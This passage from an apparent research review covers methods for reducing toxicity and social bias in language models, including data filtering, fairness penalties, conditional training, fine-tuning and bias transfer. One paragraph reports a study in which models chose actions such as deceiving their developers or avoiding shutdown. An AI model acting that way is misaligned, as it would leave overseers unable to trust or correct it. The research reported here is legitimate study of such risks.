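| Lowest-quality text, strict filter | 46% | +0.7% |

Longpre and colleagues caution that the toxicity filters may have lowered the scores simply by shrinking the dataset. Yet the strict quality filter removed more than half of the text and still raised the average, so a smaller dataset does not necessarily produce a worse model. The lower scores may be partly explained by the fact that toxic text is often well written. In their analysis, the most toxic documents scored higher for quality than the least toxic ones, and books were unusually high in both quality and profanity.

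The toxicity filters also made models worse at recognising toxic text, and the models that did this best were trained on data with the *least* toxic text removed. Quality filters, by contrast, made models more likely to write toxic text. A company building a tool for content moderators would therefore want different data from one building a tutor for children, which fits the survey's point that no single choice suits every use. These effects persisted after fine-tuning, so the companies could not expect a shared model to serve both equally well, even if each fine-tuned it a little.

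None of this shows what happens to stereotypes. Some prompts concerned gender, race and religion, but the team counted toxic replies, and a reply can be stereotyped without being toxic.

### A case for keeping some toxic text

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, go further and argue that some toxic text in pretraining makes a model easier to correct later. Their reasoning concerns how a network stores ideas. A network seems to represent many ideas as directions in the space of its internal numbers, and it has more ideas than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. If $v_i$ is the direction for idea $i$, with length 1, they define the idea's entanglement as its greatest overlap with any other:

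$$\max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

A concept's entanglement is 0 if its direction is perpendicular to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as another. In a tiny artificial network, a concept that rarely appeared in the data was more entangled than the rest, and adding examples of it reduced the overlap. If a model has seen little toxic text, its direction for toxicity may overlap with the direction for something useful, in which case a developer who suppresses toxicity will damage the useful concept too.

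To test this on language, the team trained roughly billion-weight models on C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive content. They kept the amount of C4 constant and raised the share of 4chan from 0% to 25%, which gave datasets of 20 to 26 billion tokens. They then tried several corrections and scored the toxicity of the models' continuations from 0 to 100, using prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of harmless and hateful statements about 13 minority groups.

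| Correction after pretraining | C4 only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred answers (DPO) | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

Steering shifts a model's activations away from the toxicity direction as it generates text. The model trained on 4chan data started out more toxic but ended up less toxic after every correction. The advantage was large for steering and DPO, and small for supervised fine-tuning. With weak steering, it predicted ordinary web text almost as well as the model trained without that data. Stronger steering lowered its toxicity score to 2.6 but made its predictions considerably worse.

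This result supports the survey's advice to correct finished models, since it suggests that filtering the data beforehand can make later correction harder. It also shows that the choice of pretraining data affects how well later correction works, so developers can't treat the two as alternatives. The 10% figure is probably a poor guide for other datasets because C4 is unusually clean. About 0.6% of its documents are toxic, according to Welbl and colleagues, compared with 4.3% in the data for GPT-2, and ordinary web text may already contain enough toxic text. Li and colleagues say that developers should find the right share by experiment, and they leave open whether the effect extends beyond toxicity.

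### A fairness penalty in the loss

One-step debiasing leaves the text alone and changes what the training run optimises. Bordia and Bowman (2019), in *Identifying and Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models*, provide an early example for language models. Their loss has the usual two parts:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{language}} + \lambda \, \lVert NB \rVert_F^2$$

The first part measures errors in predicting the next word. The second is a penalty that measures gender information in the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. The training procedure subtracts one embedding from the other in pairs such as "man" and "woman" or "king" and "queen". The main directions of these differences form the columns of $B$. The rows of $N$ are the embeddings of words that ought to be neutral, such as "doctor". Multiplying the two matrices gives the gender components of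 each neutral word, and the penalty is the sum of their squares. The procedure recalculates both matrices as the embeddings change.

Suppose each embedding has two numbers, the first of which represents gender, and the embedding for "nurse" is (0.6, 0.8). The word adds $0.36\lambda$ to the loss. Training could remove this penalty by reducing the 0.6 to zero. But if "she" often follows "nurse" in the training text, the 0.6 helps the model predict it, and removing the 0.6 raises the first part of the loss. The weight $\lambda$ determines which effect is larger.

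Bordia and Bowman tested the penalty on LSTMs, an older kind of network, with three small datasets. The table below gives the results for WikiText-2, about two million words of Wikipedia. The researchers measured how strongly each word tended to appear near male or female words, both in the training text and in a million tokens generated by the model. Carry-over is the slope of the second measurement against the first, so a slope of 0.29 means that a word's gender association was roughly 29% as strong in the generated text as in the training text. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about the next word, and lower is better.

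| Weight $\lambda$ | Carry-over of bias | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 | 67.7 |
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 67.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 67.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 69.1 |
| 1.0 | 0.27 | 69.6 |

A small penalty removed about a third of the carry-over with almost no harm to predictions. A large one made predictions worse and lost most or all of the benefit, which the researchers attribute to unstable training. Increasing the penalty's weight therefore doesn't simply trade accuracy for fairness, and a developer has to find a good value by trial, which would take several small training runs before a large one. On a sample of news articles, a weight of 0.5 worked best, cutting the carry-over from 0.22 to 0.14 and slightly improving perplexity.

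The penalty acts only on the model's input word embeddings. Applying it to the output embeddings as well made the predictions much worse. Bias can also survive elsewhere in the network, and Bordia and Bowman think their models very likely still had significant bias that their measure could not detect.

*Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models with a Gender-Equalizing Loss Function* (2019) instead describes a penalty on the output that encourages the model to give equal probabilities to paired words such as "he" and "she". It reduced gender bias in the generated text. This is close to the kind of modest goal that the theorems on error rates do not rule out. A developer would have to relax the penalty when the gender is clear, as in a sentence about someone's mother, or the model would learn to get pronouns wrong.

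Both experiments show that a fairness term can reduce a specific bias while a language model learns to predict text. They don't resolve the survey's objection about models with many uses, because the researchers studied one bias and one task.

### Marking bad text instead of removing it

A penalty discourages a model from learning something, and a filter prevents it from learning it. Conditional training does neither. The model learns from both good and bad text, and also learns which is which. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, compared it with filtering, three other altered objectives and ordinary pretraining. It works as follows:

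1. A classifier scores every sentence in the training data, for example for toxicity.
2. The developer chooses a threshold and puts a marker for "good" or "bad" in front of each sentence.
3. The model learns to predict the marked text in the ordinary way, including the markers.
4. When someone uses the model, the software puts the "good" marker first, and the model continues with the kind of text that usually follows it.

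If $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ are the sentences of a document and $c_1, c_2, \ldots$ are their markers, training maximises

$$\log \pi(c_1, x_1, c_2, x_2, \ldots)$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model assigns. The user then draws text from $\pi(\,\cdot \mid c_1 = \text{good})$.

Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 sentences are toxic, and that the classifier catches 45 of them with no false alarms. An ordinary model that imitates the data would write toxic sentences about 5% of the time. The 955 sentences marked "good" include 5 toxic ones, so a model that imitates the "good" sentences would write toxic ones about 0.5% of the time.

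Korbak and colleagues trained models with 124 million weights on 3.32 billion tokens. The average toxicity score of the generated text fell from 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining to 0.0011 with conditional training, which adds markers to the training text to show whether it is toxic. The same classifier supplied the markers and the scores, which probably makes the improvement look larger than it is. After fine-tuning on standard language tasks, the conditionally trained models did about as well as ordinary ones. Filtering also reduced unwanted text, but it harmed general ability the most in two of the three experiments, those on personal information, such as phone numbers, and on badly formatted computer code.

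The team then compared using the method early and late, which bears on the survey's recommendation. They switched ordinary models to conditional training halfway or nine tenths of the way through pretraining, so that every model read the same amount of text. The score for personal information was 0.0013 with markers throughout, 0.0018 with markers in the second half and 0.0023 with markers in the last tenth. Early use also gave better protection against an automated attack that searched for prompts to bring out personal information. The attack took ten rounds to bring the model trained with markers throughout to the score that a fine-tuned model reached after one.

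These "late" runs used at least a tenth of the training budget, far more than the 0.1% to 1.6% that the researchers cite as typical for fine-tuning. Learning good behaviour from the start still worked better than learning bad behaviour and correcting it afterwards, at least with the same technique. The experiment did not include a competitive version of training from human feedback, because the team's attempts at it gave poor results.

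Conditional training also weakens the objection that a developer has to choose one goal for everyone. A user who needs toxic examples to train a content filter can request them with the "bad" marker, because the model has kept what it learned from toxic text. The developer still chooses the classifier and the threshold, but that choice is easier to reverse than deleting data.

The method would be harder to apply to social bias. A classifier can mark an insult, but an excess of male surgeons in a collection can't be traced to any single sentence. Markers might catch openly stated stereotypes, but correcting the overrepresentation of one group would still require rewriting or rebalancing the text.

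### Safer pretraining at a larger scale

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) combined several of these ideas in models with 1.7 billion weights. They scored 600 billion tokens of text for safety and had a language model rewrite much of the harmful material. For example, it turned a web page showing a postcard of a lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what lynching was and why it happened. The researchers also created dialogues in which an assistant refuses dangerous requests, and articles explaining why such requests are harmful.

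After pretraining, all the models received the same kind of safety fine-tuning, after which they refused nearly every harmful request. The team then fine-tuned them on harmless school mathematics problems and tested them again. The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests.

| Pretraining data | Compliance after mathematics fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
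| With harmful text rewritten | 33.6% |
| With refusals added | 25.1% |
| With moral education added | 20.0% |
| With warning tags added | 8.4% |

Training on only the safest text made the model slightly worse than training on unfiltered text. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model doesn't learn how to respond to harmful material if it has never seen any. Li and colleagues found something similar with 4chan data. Rewriting the harmful material worked better than removing it, and the full method didn't lower scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.

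The team scattered a special warning tag, similar to Korbak and colleagues' markers, through harmful passages. When the finished model writes, a search procedure discards the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to the tag. The last row of the table therefore combines a change to pretraining with a change to how the model generates text. Pretraining still mattered, because compliance was about 30% when the team introduced the tags only during fine-tuning.

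This is a problem for a company that relies on fine-tuning alone, because a customer who adapts the company's model to a harmless task can unintentionally weaken its safety training. However, a model that refuses to write malware can still assume that programmers are men, and the experiment only measured compliance with requests for things like malware and fraud.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens to study whether stories and articles about AI affect how a model behaves as an AI assistant. Their test gives the model a choice between two actions, one of which is bad, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. A model trained on ordinary text chose the bad action 45% of the time. Filtering out most discussion of AI reduced this to 31%, while adding about 1% of artificial text about well-behaved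 AI systems reduced it to 9%.

The team wrote the added text around the scenarios in these questions, but the effect was just as strong on held-out textbook questions, where bad choices fell from 40% to 6%. The effect also persisted after both models received identical fine-tuning. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the added text chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The average score on seven standard tests of ability fell by at most four percentage points.

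Two of the results complicate the case for early intervention. Adding the text only in the last tenth of training gave most of the benefit, so a developer could improve an existing model without starting again. But that last tenth was 50 billion tokens, about twice as much as Li and colleagues used for an entire model. Also, a model trained on extra stories about *badly* behaved AI was worse than the ordinary model before fine-tuning but better afterward, much as the model trained on 4chan data was easier to detoxify.

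For social bias, the most useful hint from this work is that adding good examples did more than removing bad ones. A developer could try adding text about female engineers and male nurses. This might not work as well, because the text that shapes a model's assumptions about engineers makes up far more of the web than stories about AI do.

### How far these models are from current ones

Tice and colleagues estimate that each of their training runs took about 20,000 H100-hours. By Epoch AI's estimate, Grok 4 took about 12,000 times as many, and it is no longer a leading model. Li and colleagues' models took fewer than 200 H100-hours each. The two experiments that aimed at social bias and reported detailed results were small even by these standards. FairBERTa has about 124 million weights, and Bordia and Bowman trained their networks on a few million words at most.

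Early intervention may matter more in larger models. Korbak and colleagues cite several studies in which larger language models forgot their training data less readily, which would make late correction harder. However, a larger model trained on more text may need a smaller share of toxic examples to represent toxicity clearly, and companies now put much more effort into training after pretraining than researchers did in these experiments.

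Experiments on small models can also miss an effect that appears in larger ones. Longpre and colleagues tested whether models do worse on text from years other than those covered by their pretraining data. They found no significant effect in models with 20 million weights. They did find one in models with 1.5 billion weights, and fine-tuning on text from the same year as the test text did not remove it.

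## Experiments that fine-tune a finished model

Parraga and colleagues recommend fine-tuning partly because it costs far less than pretraining. The savings are useful only if fine-tuning reduces bias and the reduction lasts through further training. In small language models, fine-tuning reduces gender bias fairly reliably but is less effective against racial and religious bias. Researchers disagree about how much bias from pretraining remains after fine-tuning.

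### What fine-tuning changes and what it costs

A common way to debias a finished language model is to continue its word-prediction training on text in which a program has swapped the demographic groups mentioned. This fine-tuning needs only a small dataset, whereas Qian and colleagues rewrote an entire pretraining dataset in a similar way.

Full fine-tuning lets every weight change. Parameter-efficient methods freeze the original weights and train a small number of new ones:

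- An adapter is a small network inside each layer. It compresses the layer's output into a shorter list of numbers, expands it again and adds the result to the original output.
- Prefix tuning adds trained vectors to every layer's attention calculation, in which the model combines information from different words.
- Prompt tuning adds trained vectors only to the input, in front of the user's words. These learned prompts are lists of numbers that need not match any real words.
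- LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices to a large frozen matrix of weights.

The number of new weights is easy to calculate. The standard version of BERT has 12 layers and represents each token with 768 numbers. If an adapter compresses these to 16, it needs $768 \times 16$ weights to compress them and as many to expand them, plus 16 and 768 constants. The total is

$$12 \times (2 \times 768 \times 16 + 16 + 768) = 304{,}320$$

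which is 0.28% of BERT's 109.5 million weights. Prefix tuning with 16 positions trains two vectors per position in every layer, or $12 \times 2 \times 16 \times 768 = 294{,}912$ numbers. A learned prompt of the same length has only $16 \times 768 = 12{,}288$. With LoRA, a frozen matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16.8 million weights, while two trained matrices of 4,096 by 8 have 65,536 between them, or 0.4% as many.

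Parameter-efficient fine-tuning reduces computation much less than it reduces the number of trained weights. Training takes about six operations per weight and token, and only two of them calculate how to change the weight. Freezing a weight saves only those two, so freezing nearly all the weights cuts the computation by only about a third. *An Empirical Analysis of Parameter-Efficient Methods for Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models* (Xie and Lukasiewicz, 2023) reports training times that fit this estimate. On one graphics processor, BERT took about six hours with full fine-tuning and four to five with the parameter-efficient methods. GPT-2 took about seven hours with full fine-tuning and five with the parameter-efficient methods.

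Memory matters more for large models. Adam, a common training algorithm, needs three extra numbers for every weight that it trains. At four bytes per number, this comes to 1.3 gigabytes for BERT and 84 gigabytes for a model with seven billion weights. Adapters avoid nearly all of this by freezing the model's weights, but the developer still has to load those weights, so adapters don't remove the memory obstacle that Parraga and colleagues described for OPT.

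Fine-tuning takes little computation mainly because it uses little data. If a model learned from a trillion tokens in pretraining, fine-tuning it on 100 million takes one ten-thousandth of the computation, even if every weight changes. The small size of adapters has a different benefit. It lets a developer keep a separate file of new weights for each use. A university and a lender could share one model and each load an adapter for its own notion of fairness, much like the arrangement the survey describes.

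### Small changes to GPT-2 and CLIP

The survey's example of debiasing GPT-2 by changing about 1% of its weights comes from Gira, Zhang and Lee (2022), *Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models via Efficient Fine-Tuning*. They wanted to avoid catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network learns something new. They took the approach from earlier work that taught a language model entirely different tasks while freezing the layers that do most of the computation.

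Their choice of data makes the result harder to interpret. According to their code repository, *debiasing lms*, they fine-tuned on WinoBias and CrowS-Pairs, two datasets that researchers normally use to measure bias. WinoBias tests whether stereotypes affect how a model interprets the pronoun in sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients". They trained on 80% of the combined data and kept 10% for the final test. A model could do well on that test because it has learned what such sentences look like, without changing how it writes about men and women elsewhere.

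Learned prompts can debias models that match images with text. In *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away*, Berg, Hall and colleagues (2022) froze CLIP and trained two vectors to place before queries such as "a photo of a smart person". Before debiasing, the top results for this query were mostly men. The team assumed that a person's gender should not affect how well a photograph matches such a query. They trained a second network to predict gender from the match scores, and trained the vectors to make that prediction fail.

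A model can meet this goal uselessly by giving every photograph the same score. Training against the second network alone cut two measures of gender bias by 69% and 80%, but it also reduced CLIP's accuracy at finding the right photograph for a caption by a quarter. Berg and colleagues therefore combined this goal with CLIP's usual training objective on ordinary captioned photographs, and the bias measures then fell by 52% and 65%. The measure that fell by 52%, from 0.233 to 0.113, compares the gender split among the top 1,000 results with a target split. If the target is even, the larger group's share dropped from about 63% to 56%. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by only 1%. CLIP became slightly more accurate at finding photographs, probably partly because the test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs.

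Each training run took about three hours on one graphics processor. The correction carried over only partly to a different collection of faces, where one bias measure fell by 37% and the other rose by 17%. Training against gender bias also reduced measured racial bias by 40% to 45%, even though the team used no race labels, but the racial bias had started more than twice as large as the gender bias.

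The survey cites this method in support of late debiasing, but if someone has the original data and the money to repeat pretraining, Berg and colleagues "strongly encourage" them to curate the data ethically and consider fairness from the start.

### Gender, race and religion

Xie and Lukasiewicz compared several methods under the same conditions. They rewrote Wikipedia text to swap the groups it mentioned, then trained BERT and GPT-2 on a fifth of the result for two passes. The table gives their results for gender. StereoSet, like CrowS-Pairs, tests how often a model prefers the more stereotyped sentence, so 50 is again the ideal score.

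| Method | BERT, CrowS-Pairs | BERT, StereoSet | GPT-2, CrowS-Pairs | GPT-2, StereoSet | GPT-2, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 57.3 | 60.3 | 56.9 | 62.7 | 29.7 |
| Full fine-tuning | 56.1 | 56.4 | 55.9 | 61.9 | 81.8 |
| Prefix tuning | 53.6 | 57.8 | 54.7 | 61.4 | 31.4 |
| Prompt tuning | 57.6 | 58.1 | 54.1 | 61.3 | 30.6 |
| Adapters | 51.7 | 56.0 | 52.3 | 60.3 | 35.3 |

Adapters reduced gender bias most on both tests and in both models. Full fine-tuning, which changed several hundred times as many weights, reduced it less and made GPT-2 much worse at predicting ordinary text. This supports the survey's claim that small changes can preserve what a model has learned. In a test of factual knowledge, the parameter-efficient methods lowered how often the right answer was among a model's top ten predictions by at most about seven percentage points, and in some cases raised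 it.

The changes are smaller than they look. CrowS-Pairs has only 262 pairs about gender, so the best result for BERT means that it preferred the stereotype in about 15 fewer pairs than before. On StereoSet, which has 1,026 gender examples, GPT-2 with adapters still preferred the stereotype 60% of the time.

The methods worked less well for race and religion. In three of eight combinations of model, test and type of bias, no parameter-efficient method produced a statistically significant improvement, and some scores got worse. BERT rated the stereotyped sentence as more likely in 63% of the CrowS-Pairs examples about religion before debiasing, but in 68% with adapters and 83% with a learned prompt. Adapters also raised GPT-2's score for race on the same test, from 59.7% to 61.3%.

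These attempts also needed more new weights. The small adapters that worked for gender were not enough, so Xie and Lukasiewicz tried larger ones. For religion, they compressed each list of 768 numbers only to 384, which by the formula adds 7.1 million weights. That is equal to about 6.5% of BERT's own, well above the "less than 1%" that made the approach attractive.

Xie and Lukasiewicz suspect that the rewriting method is the cause. Their word lists for race and religion were shorter than the list for gender and contained more ambiguous words. For example, "black" can describe a car as easily as a person, whereas "he" nearly always refers to a male. A method that adjusts the model's word probabilities during use did better overall on race and religion. Fine-tuning may therefore reduce these biases if it has better data, but producing that data runs into the same labelling problem that makes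 pre-processing difficult for small groups.

### Larger language models

*A Trip Towards Fairness*, by Ranaldi, Ruzzetti and colleagues (2023), applied LoRA to three families of open language models, OPT, LLaMA and BLOOM, with up to seven billion weights. The models were fine-tuned on the rewritten passages that Qian and colleagues had collected from crowdworkers, and training changed fewer than 0.5% of the weights. The table shows how often each model preferred the stereotyped sentence on StereoSet, with gender, profession, race and religion combined.

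| Model and number of weights | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million | 62.8% | 61.9% |
| OPT, 1.3 billion | 66.0% | 64.6% |
| OPT, 2.7 billion | 66.8% | 64.3% |
| OPT, 6.7 billion | 66.8% | 64.5% |
| LLaMA, 7 billion | 65.7% | 65.1% |
| BLOOM, 560 million | 58.7% | 58.9% |
| BLOOM, 1.7 billion | 60.3% | 61.1% |
| BLOOM, 3 billion | 61.4% | 62.0% |
| BLOOM, 7.1 billion | 62.8% | 62.2% |

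Fine-tuning improved OPT's scores by one to two and a half points and LLaMA's by about half a point, but did not improve BLOOM's. At similar sizes, BLOOM models without fine-tuning still scored better than the fine-tuned OPT and LLaMA models. Ranaldi and colleagues attribute this to BLOOM's training data, which more than 100 people helped select and clean. They suggest that selecting data carefully may be a better use of effort than debiasing afterwards.

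That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison can't prove it, because the families differ in much more than curation. BLOOM was generally worse at predicting English sentences, and a model that understood nothing would get the ideal score of 50% by guessing. But BLOOM was about as good as LLaMA at preferring meaningful sentences to meaningless ones, so weak language ability isn't the whole explanation. Curation also did little to reduce gender bias. The largest BLOOM model preferred the stereotype in 67.6% of the gender examples, compared with 69.1% for the largest OPT model.

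Fine-tuning did not noticeably reduce OPT's or LLaMA's scores on general language tasks. BLOOM scored lower on nearly every task after fine-tuning, so its users would have had a less capable model without any benefit. A company should measure a model's bias before trying to reduce it.

Companies also fine-tune models for reasons other than fairness. Instruction tuning, for example, turns a model that continues text into one that answers requests by training it on examples of requests and good answers. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after this stage. For each of 40 occupations, the paper measured how much more often the model took a male pronoun than a female one to refer to the person with that job. The average gap fell from 40.9 to 34.1 percentage points in Mistral 7B and from 30.9 to 29.5 in Falcon 40B.

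Instruction tuning hardly changed the pattern of bias. Across occupations, the correlation between the gaps before and after tuning was 0.99 for Mistral and 0.98 for Falcon, so the same occupations remained the most stereotyped. The correlation does not measure whether the stereotypes weakened, because halving every gap would have given a correlation of 1. The average gap is a better measure of improvement, and it fell by about a sixth for Mistral and a twentieth for Falcon. Neither model is close to the leading systems of 2026, whose developers put far more work into the later stages of training.

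Much of that work is preference training, which teaches a model to favour the kinds of answers people prefer. Li and colleagues' experiment with 4chan posts showed that the effect of preference training on toxicity can depend on the pretraining data. The experiment did not establish whether preference training removes stereotypes, or whether its effect on them depends on pretraining in the same way.

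### When a new dataset outweighs pretraining

All these studies tested the debiased model itself. In practice, a company often takes a shared model and fine-tunes it again for its own task. The bias transfer hypothesis holds that stereotypes from pretraining then appear in the new task. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tested this with RoBERTa on two tasks. One was to identify people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies. The other was to recognise toxic comments among just under 130,000 from Wikipedia's discussion pages.

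Before fine-tuning for each task, the team altered RoBERTa's bias by removing gender information from its embeddings, adding random noise, or replacing the pretrained weights with random ones. These changes made little difference to the occupation classifier. It was 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon's biography that used "he" as one that used "she", whether or not the team had removed gender information first. Even a model with no pretraining showed nearly the same pattern of gender gaps across occupations, with a correlation of 0.93.

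The fine-tuning data explained most of the bias. When the share of biographies using "she" in an occupation was 10% higher, the classifier's rate of recognising women relative to men was 6.5% higher. Changes in RoBERTa's own pronoun preferences had a much smaller effect, in the opposite direction from what the hypothesis predicts.

Another part of the experiment shows that pretraining does matter, though the previous result seems to suggest otherwise. For the toxicity task, the team deleted every comment that mentioned certain groups, such as gay or Jewish people, from the fine-tuning data. They then compared each classifier's bias across 50 such terms with the ordinary classifier's. A correlation of 1 would mean the same pattern of bias, and 0 an unrelated one.

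| | All comments kept | Comments mentioning the groups removed |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained RoBERTa | 1 (the ordinary classifier) | 0.93 |
| RoBERTa without pretraining | 0.64 | 0.09 |

The usual pattern of bias disappeared only when the model had neither pretraining nor comments about the groups to learn it from. Either source alone could produce much of the bias. The pretrained model rated the single word "gay" as toxic. Steed and colleagues suggest it had learned this association from insults on the web, so deleting comments could not remove it.

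Skipping pretraining reduced accuracy on the toxicity task from 94% to 67%, which makes it impractical as a remedy. The comparison also doesn't show how a model pretrained on fairer text would behave. Removing gender information from the embeddings is a limited remedy too, because it leaves the rest of the network unchanged. FairBERTa, which kept some of its advantage over RoBERTa after ordinary fine-tuning, is a better test of early correction.

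### When bias survives a fair dataset

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, studied image classifiers and found much more carry-over. They explain it with a simple model that adds up weighted features. Suppose a classifier has learned to score photographs as

$$2 \times (\text{dog-like shape}) + 3 \times (\text{person present})$$

because people appeared with the dogs in its training data but not with the cats. A developer now fine-tunes it on photographs without people. For each photograph, training changes the weights $w$ in proportion to

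$$(\sigma(w \cdot x) - y)\,x$$

where $x$ lists the features, $y$ is the correct answer and $\sigma(w \cdot x)$ is the predicted probability of a dog. The feature for people is always zero, so its weight never changes. After any amount of this training, a cat sitting next to a person still gets three extra points for being a dog.

Real networks behaved similarly. Salman and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs in which people appeared with dogs but never with cats, then fine-tuned it on 970 photographs without any people. The classifier remained highly sensitive to people, even when the team retrained every layer.

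Under the model of weighted features, a possible remedy is to include the missing feature in balanced proportions. The team tested this on a classifier that judged age from faces. Its original data contained 4,000 old men and 1,000 old women, but 1,000 young men and 4,000 young women, so it learned to treat men as old. The team then fine-tuned it on 2,500 new faces from each of the four groups. Its judgement of age still depended more on gender than that of a classifier whose original data had been balanced. This result shows that a carefully balanced fine-tuning set can fail to correct a biased model, although the classifier was small and the team had exaggerated the original bias.

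The result also depends on how much of the network is retrained. In another test, the team put a yellow square on some photographs of dogs in the original data, then fine-tuned the classifier on images where the square appeared equally often in every class. Retraining only the last layer left some of the false association between the square and dogs, while retraining all the layers removed it. Adapters and LoRA fall between these two methods because they affect many layers but leave the original weights in place. The experiment doesn't show how well they would remove such an association.

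### How further training undoes a correction

If fine-tuning can replace what a model learned in pretraining, it can also undo a debiasing correction, which researchers call "fairness forgetting". For example, a customer might fine-tune a developer's debiased language model on ordinary biographies and restore the stereotypes. The developer's correction is as vulnerable to fine-tuning as one made in pretraining, and perhaps more so, because it usually uses much less data.

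The effect of debiasing isn't always lost in later fine-tuning. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) reports experiments in which a language model was fine-tuned on one task with a fairness objective, given a new output layer, and then fine-tuned on another task without any fairness measures. The tasks included recognising hate speech and predicting occupations. The final model was less biased than it would have been without the first step. Steed and colleagues consider this compatible with their own results, since in both cases a round of fine-tuning partly overwrote the bias from pretraining.

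In *PEFTDebias*, Agarwal, Veerubhotla and Bansal (2023) tried to protect the correction by freezing it. They first trained a small set of new weights, such as an adapter or a learned prompt, on rewritten text while BERT stayed fixed. They then froze the new weights and trained BERT itself on the final task, which in principle can't erase what the frozen weights contain.

The results were modest. When models identified occupations from biographies, the average gap between men and women was 13.1 percentage points without debiasing. Debiasing all of BERT before fine-tuning it reduced the gap only to 12.9, so almost none of the correction remained. A frozen prompt reduced it to 12.0, but frozen adapters and frozen LoRA weights raised it slightly, to 13.2 and 13.7. The prompt helped more with hate speech detection, where it roughly halved the excess false alarms on comments mentioning racial groups.

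Agarwal and colleagues also applied the frozen weights to tasks the weights had not been trained on. On a test of gender stereotypes where the ideal score is 1, a learned prompt raised the score from 0.02 to 0.21, but the other methods changed it very little. The prompt did not reduce the excess of false alarms on a second hate speech dataset.

Freezing weights limits forgetting, but the unfrozen layers can still learn from new data. If that data links surgeons with men, those layers can learn the link and counteract the correction. This approach also depends on the customer's cooperation, because anyone who downloads an open model can delete the adapter or train it further. Maini and colleagues' mathematics experiment showed that people can weaken a model's safety training unintentionally, and a customer could lose a fairness correction just as easily.

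### Why the transfer studies disagree

One reason the studies disagree is that researchers have measured different things before and after fine-tuning. Steed and colleagues first measured whether RoBERTa preferred "he" or "she" in short sentences about jobs, then whether a classifier recognised men's and women's biographies equally well. A model could improve on one without improving on the other. Sivakumar and colleagues think such mismatches explain much of the disagreement, and they used the same sentences and the same measure before and after fine-tuning. The high correlations they found support this explanation, but they also studied different models and a different kind of fine-tuning, so mismatched measures may not be the only cause.

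Summaries of this research can also exaggerate the disagreement. *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (2024) lists Steed and colleagues' work among six studies that found no correlation between bias before and after fine-tuning. Steed and colleagues did find correlations, 0.43 for occupations and 0.59 for toxicity, but argued that they arose mostly because the pretraining and fine-tuning texts contained the same stereotypes.

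The tasks also differ. A model fine-tuned to classify biographies by occupation gets a new output layer, which has to learn from the new data how to recognize each occupation. An instruction-tuned model still predicts words, as it did in pretraining, and can keep using the associations between pronouns and jobs that it learned then.

The amount of new data probably matters too. Steed and colleagues had hundreds of thousands of biographies to outweigh what RoBERTa had already learned, while Salman and colleagues used 970 photographs in one test and 10,000 in another. But a large dataset is not enough if it never includes the misleading feature. Salman and colleagues also fine-tuned an ImageNet classifier on 50,000 small pictures of animals and vehicles. Adding a yellow circle to a picture still skewed the classifier's predictions, because it had learned about tennis balls from ImageNet and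 nothing in the new pictures corrected this. The circle did not have this effect on a classifier trained only on the new pictures.

The most important difference between the two studies is their fine-tuning data. The biographies contained the stereotypes that Steed and colleagues were trying to remove, so a model without them could learn them again. Salman and colleagues' fine-tuning data did not contain the bias, so any that remained had to come from the original training. These findings are compatible, because a model can learn bias from its fine-tuning data and can also keep earlier bias after fine-tuning on fair data. The results for deleted comments suggest that RoBERTa does both.

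### Who gains from early and late correction

Suppose a bank fine-tunes a model on a million past loan decisions, which largely replace what the model learned in pretraining. Correcting the pretraining data would then do little for the bank's applicants. A correction the developer made by fine-tuning before release would do no better, because the loan decisions would replace that too. The bank would have to correct its own data and test its own model, as Steed and colleagues advise. This fits the survey's argument that the people who know how a model will be used should debias it.

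By contrast, fine-tuning on a charity's 500 labelled examples will leave most of the model as it was, including any stereotypes the examples don't cover. The charity would have to discover those stereotypes and find enough data to remove them, while a correction in pretraining might spare it and thousands of other users the work. Late correction may still be enough for some biases. In CLIP, for example, balancing the data for the last tenth of training largely removed the preference for "man" over "woman", but it did much less to reduce bias about occupations.

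The survey recommends fine-tuning especially to people who can't afford to train their own model. Many of them also have little data and can train only a small part of the network. The most bias from pretraining is likely to survive under these conditions.

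## Experiments with prompts and other changes at the time of use

Prompting, one half of what Parraga and colleagues recommend, is often the only kind of debiasing available to companies that can reach a model only through its developer's servers. It requires no dataset or graphics processor, and a customer can rewrite a prompt in a minute.

Other changes at the time of use require more access to the model than prompting does. Some need the probability of every possible next word, which many services don't reveal, and others alter the numbers inside the network as it runs. In the experiments, the most reliable methods for language models needed the most access, so a customer who can only write instructions is limited to some of the weakest methods.

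### Suppressing words that a biased prompt makes likely

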